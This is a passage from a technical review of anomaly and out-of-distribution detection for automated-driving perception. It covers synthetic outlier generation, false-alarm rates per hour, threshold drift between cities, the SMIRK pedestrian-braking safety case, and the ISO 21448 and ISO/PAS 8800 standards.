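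DOoD's developers also tested detectors on more varied normal data with their ADE-OoD benchmark, which has 111 indoor and outdoor images and 150 normal classes instead of 19. DOoD had an average precision of 63.0% and an FPR95 of 36.5%. RbA had a slightly higher average precision, 66.8%, but its FPR95 was 82.4%, and Mask2Anomaly's average precision fell to 18.2%. Detectors that don't use reconstruction can therefore also struggle with varied scenes, and some of their success on roads probably depends on road scenes having few classes.

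DOoD reduces the copying problem by withholding the surroundings of each square, but diffusion doesn't remove it. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a diffusion model that reconstructs whole city images also reproduces unseen objects. *Anomalies by Synthesis*, which edits unfamiliar things out of a photograph, comes closest, but it covers off-road driving. Repeating the Berkeley DeepDrive experiment with a diffusion model and measuring the error inside the outlines of the motorcycles would answer the question directly.

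### Generators that make training examples

Researchers now also use generative models to produce the unfamiliar objects for outlier exposure. In 2020, Nitsch and colleagues used a GAN to generate training outliers for vehicle perception. A generator's ability to draw things that don't belong in the normal data becomes useful in this role.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to paint objects into street photographs:

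1. They asked ChatGPT for a list of things that would be unusual in a street. It included animals and household items.
2. Stable Diffusion replaced some known objects with things from the list and painted others onto free stretches of road.
3. Grounding DINO checked each result and drew a tight box around the new object.
4. An ordinary object detector trained on these images, with "unknown" as an additional class.

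The checking step is necessary because the generator sometimes paints the wrong object. For example, it may paint another car when prompted to replace a car with a penguin, and the detector would then learn to treat cars as unknown objects. The group restored the original image in such cases. They found that accurate boxes and labels mattered more than the number or kind of painted objects.

The detector outputs boxes instead of pixel scores, so its results don't fit in the earlier table. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on the OoDIS benchmark, which scores each object separately. Its best versions reached an average precision of 57.6% on road obstacles, up from a previous best of 48.5%; 29.4% on anomalies anywhere in the scene, up from 22.7%; and 39.2% on Fishyscapes, up from 22.7%.

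A second test compared detectors trained with and without painted objects. On road obstacles, training with painted objects raised the share of objects found from 25.5% to 85.2%. VOS, a detector that creates artificial outliers among a network's internal features and generates no images, found 2.9%. The detector trained with painted objects produced 471 false boxes and 474 correct ones. On Lost and Found, it found 64.6% of the objects, with about two false boxes for each correct one.

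When anomalies could appear anywhere in the scene, the detector trained without painted objects found slightly more of them (60.9%, compared with 57.3%), but it produced 6,772 false boxes, compared with 1,222 for the detector trained with painted objects. Some of these test images show flocks of sheep, while the training images contained at most three painted objects each. Developers who use generated outliers therefore still have to guess what unfamiliar objects will look like and where they will appear.

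## How reliable would such a detector have to be in a vehicle?

A detector that can make a car brake hard would probably have to keep false alarms below one frame in a million. A benchmark with a few hundred images is too small to measure a rate that low. A detector whose alarms only slow the car gently or save a recording would not need to be nearly as reliable.

### From error rates to alarms per hour

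A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A detector that scores whole frames and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones would flag 360 of them in an hour of ordinary driving.

Because anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even when the benchmark scores look good. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 contains a real anomaly, and that the detector catches 95% of these frames but also flags 5% of the normal ones. Out of a million frames, 100 contain an anomaly, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal frames. The share of alarms that are correct is

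95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one normal frame in 10,500.

Pixel scores alone don't determine how often a detector would raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly marks 0.05% of road pixels and the road fills 300,000 pixels, it marks 150 wrong pixels per frame on average. Those pixels could form a small clump in every frame or a large patch in one frame out of a hundred. Counts of false regions are easier to convert into alarm rates. On RoadObstacle21, the maximised-entropy detector produced 0.5 false regions per image, which would be 18,000 an hour at 10 frames a second. Ordinary driving would probably produce fewer, because the benchmark has unusually varied road surfaces.

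Engineers can calculate an acceptable error rate for a detector from how often the whole vehicle may fail. Hawkins (2025) does this for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He takes the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and the number it is likely to pass, and calculates how often it may miss any one sign.

The same calculation works for unfamiliar objects, although the numbers here are invented. Suppose a car meets one dangerous unfamiliar object in its path every 10,000 km, and the developer accepts one miss per million km. The detector must then find 99% of these objects. Suppose the developer also accepts one unnecessary emergency stop every 10,000 km. At an average of 50 km/h, that distance takes 200 hours, or 7.2 million frames at 10 frames per second. If a single flagged frame could trigger the brakes,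 the detector could wrongly flag only one frame in 7.2 million. If an alarm only slowed the car slightly, one false alarm an hour might be acceptable, or one in 36,000 frames.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Hawkins points out that a car that stops for no reason risks being hit from behind and may provoke other drivers to overtake suddenly.

### Using several frames and the car's path

Frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so false alarms come in bursts. If each cause stays in view for three seconds, or 30 frames, the 360 flagged frames an hour amount to only 12 separate alarms.

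A car can also wait for several flagged frames before it reacts. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce a false-alarm rate of 5% to 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But a puddle that looks anomalous in one frame will probably look anomalous in the next 20, so the rule would hardly reduce the 12 alarms an hour. It helps mainly with brief errors, such as those from sensor noise. Misses are correlated too, so a grey plate that looks like asphalt may stay undetected until the car reaches it.

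Hawkins's stop-sign detector has to find a sign in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres, and a separate component decides from these repeated views when there is enough evidence to act. The requirements also appear to allow false detections in up to 1% of frames. That would be far too many if each one stopped the car, so that component has to filter out most of them.

Both requirements apply only to the car's planned path. If one false alarm in 20 lies on that path, the rate falls from 12 false alarms an hour to 0.6. At 50 km/h, that is still about 120 false alarms in 10,000 km, compared with the single emergency stop allowed above.

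### Setting the threshold

A developer can choose a threshold that flags 1% of normal frames from one city, but the same threshold may flag a different percentage in another. Suppose the reconstruction errors in the first city follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.005. A threshold of 0.0316 then flags 1% of normal frames. If a second city has more trees and its mean error is 0.025, the same threshold flags about 9%, or 3,300 frames an hour. In a city with plainer streets, false alarms would fall, but an unfamiliar object would have to raise the error more to be detected.

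The FPR95 scores reported in benchmarks don't measure how well a fixed threshold works when a car drives somewhere new, because FPR95 uses a new threshold for each test set, chosen using labelled anomalies.

The crash predictor SelfOracle raised alarms about four times as often in changed light or weather as in normal conditions, at the same threshold. No one seems to have published the equivalent test for a change of city. Researchers could run it on BDD100K by setting a threshold on New York images and counting false alarms on images from the San Francisco Bay Area.

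Resetting the threshold for each city requires only normal images, which are easy to collect. But conditions also change within a city, for example when a car enters a tunnel, and the new threshold needs testing. If a test produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about three over the distance tested, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a detector causes at most one false stop per 10,000 km would therefore take about 30,000 km of driving without a false stop.

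Some developers set the threshold using known anomalies, as Habib and colleagues did. They have to assume that future anomalies will produce similar scores, which nobody can check in advance.

### SMIRK, an autoencoder in a safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, put a reconstruction-based detector into an emergency-braking system for pedestrians and wrote a complete safety case for the system's machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the group warns against using it in a real vehicle. It works as follows:

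1. The radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. An object-detection network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs that part of the image. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.
4. Simple rules check that the result is physically plausible (pedestrians don't fly). If it is, the car brakes.

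An alarm from the autoencoder prevents braking, whereas an alarm in the dependability cage can trigger a stop. Borg and colleagues were worried about "ghost braking", when a car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, because the driver can't counteract it. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to cause a death, but the driver can still brake. The researchers assume other systems in the car deal with animals and other obstacles.

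The autoencoder had to reject simple shapes that the network might mistake for people. The group used cylinders to set the threshold at roughly the value where the number of rejected validation images equalled the number of outliers. They then tested SMIRK on other shapes and on pedestrian figures it had not been trained on. The table shows the errors within 80 metres, without and then with the autoencoder.

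| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Woman, man | Woman, child, male road worker |
| Other objects | Spheres, cones | Cubes, pyramids |
| False detections | 444 → 13 | 330 → 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 → 193 | 210 → 2,972 |

The autoencoder rejected every shape that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian. The remaining false detections were badly fitting bounding boxes around real pedestrians. With the autoencoder, SMIRK met its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images, which the network alone had exceeded on both sets.

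But at the same threshold, the autoencoder wrongly rejected pedestrians almost 90 times as often in the second set as in the first. Over all distances, it rejected 21 of 134,948 correctly detected pedestrians in the first set (0.016%) and 2,762 of 198,457 in the second (1.4%). Of these 2,762 images, 2,546 showed the road worker, probably because his clothes looked unlike those of the three figures used in training. All 2,762 showed pedestrians less than 50 metres away, where braking is most urgent. The simulator, the kind of road and the weather were the same in both sets, so new figures alone were enough to cause the increase in wrong rejections.

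SMIRK still met its requirements. Within 50 metres it missed 3.2% of pedestrians, below the 7% limit. In complete driving tests, it braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of which featured the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. It never braked for a shape. But 25 scenarios are too few to rule out an error that affects a small percentage of encounters. Such an error would also be hard to correct during a drive, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object in all later frames.

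The group first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the simple shapes changed the reconstruction error too little to be detected. Cropping the image to the detected object and stretching the crop to the proportions of an average pedestrian worked best. Even then, the errors were so unreliable at close range that SMIRK skips the check for objects less than 10 metres away.

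SMIRK's narrow operating domain makes the autoencoder's task much easier than it would be in a city. The car drives on rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues say the scenes barely vary apart from the clouds. The radar has already found the object, so the autoencoder only has to check whether a crop resembles a few upright figures. In a city, the crop could show someone with a pram or an umbrella, or a person half hidden by a van. An autoencoder trained on the three SMIRK figures might reject these people, while one trained on the full variety of pedestrians might also reconstruct objects that aren't people.

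### Processing time

SMIRK's pedestrian recognition took a median of 22.0 milliseconds and a maximum of 51.6, well within the 100 milliseconds between frames. At 70 km/h, the car travels about one metre in 51.6 milliseconds. The autoencoder is small and processes only a crop of the image, so these times don't apply to methods that reconstruct a whole street scene. SynBoost, which reconstructs the whole scene, needed about 1.5 seconds per image on older hardware.

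The time matters because it adds to the stopping distance:

distance = v · t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, braking itself takes about 16 metres. A detector as fast as SMIRK would add less than one metre. If it waited for three frames at 10 frames a second, it would add about 3.5 metres, which is acceptable in return for fewer false alarms. SynBoost would add 63 metres if it processed three frames one after the other, so it would have to detect the object from almost 80 metres away, where the object fills very few pixels.

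### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, for example when a perception system fails to recognise something. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, developers must search for unforeseen hazardous situations, add any they find to the known ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet any they missed. They may accept the remaining risk if it is small enough.

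Under the standard, the developer sets the limit. Its example of an acceptance criterion is one accident per "X km", with X derived from traffic statistics. The 2022 edition added a chapter on cars already in use, and its introduction mentions monitoring incidents in the field. Such monitoring can reveal a problem after it has occurred, whereas a detector reacts while the car is driving. The 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), also gives an example of how to define an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking. A developer could use a similar method for an out-of-distribution detector that controls the brakes.

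A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. According to Hawkins, developers must identify requirements that support safety measures during operation, and must report when the system meets its requirements for only some of its possible inputs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) adds that the document addresses unpredictable behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs and calls for continuous monitoring throughout the vehicle's life.

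Developers still can't look up the false-alarm rate a detector must achieve. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. It argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over.

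### What a car can do after an alarm

The right response depends partly on who is responsible for driving. Under ISO 21448, the driver must respond at Levels 1 and 2, and a person who is ready to take over must respond at Level 3. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must respond without human help. If it can't complete the trip, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the side of the road.

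Aslam and colleagues add a remote control centre to the dependability cage, which already has backup perception and an emergency stop. When the car can't resolve a problem itself, a human operator receives its camera images and laser scans and takes over responsibility for safety. The operator can change the driving mode, stop the car, drive it remotely or send someone to help. The car becomes responsible again only when the operator confirms that the problem is solved.

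A small team could handle a fleet's alarms only if they were rare. If each car raised 12 false alarms an hour, a fleet of 100 cars would produce 20 a minute. At one false alarm per car every 10 hours, the fleet would produce 10 an hour, which the team could probably handle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available, and that unnecessary interventions reduce availability.

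A car could match its response to the strength of the evidence. A single flagged frame could be enough to save a recording, because an unnecessary recording does little harm. Slowing down might require several frames with an unfamiliar object in the car's path. Before braking hard, the car should also check with radar or a laser scanner whether something solid is there, because an empty plastic bag and a rock can both have a high anomaly score.
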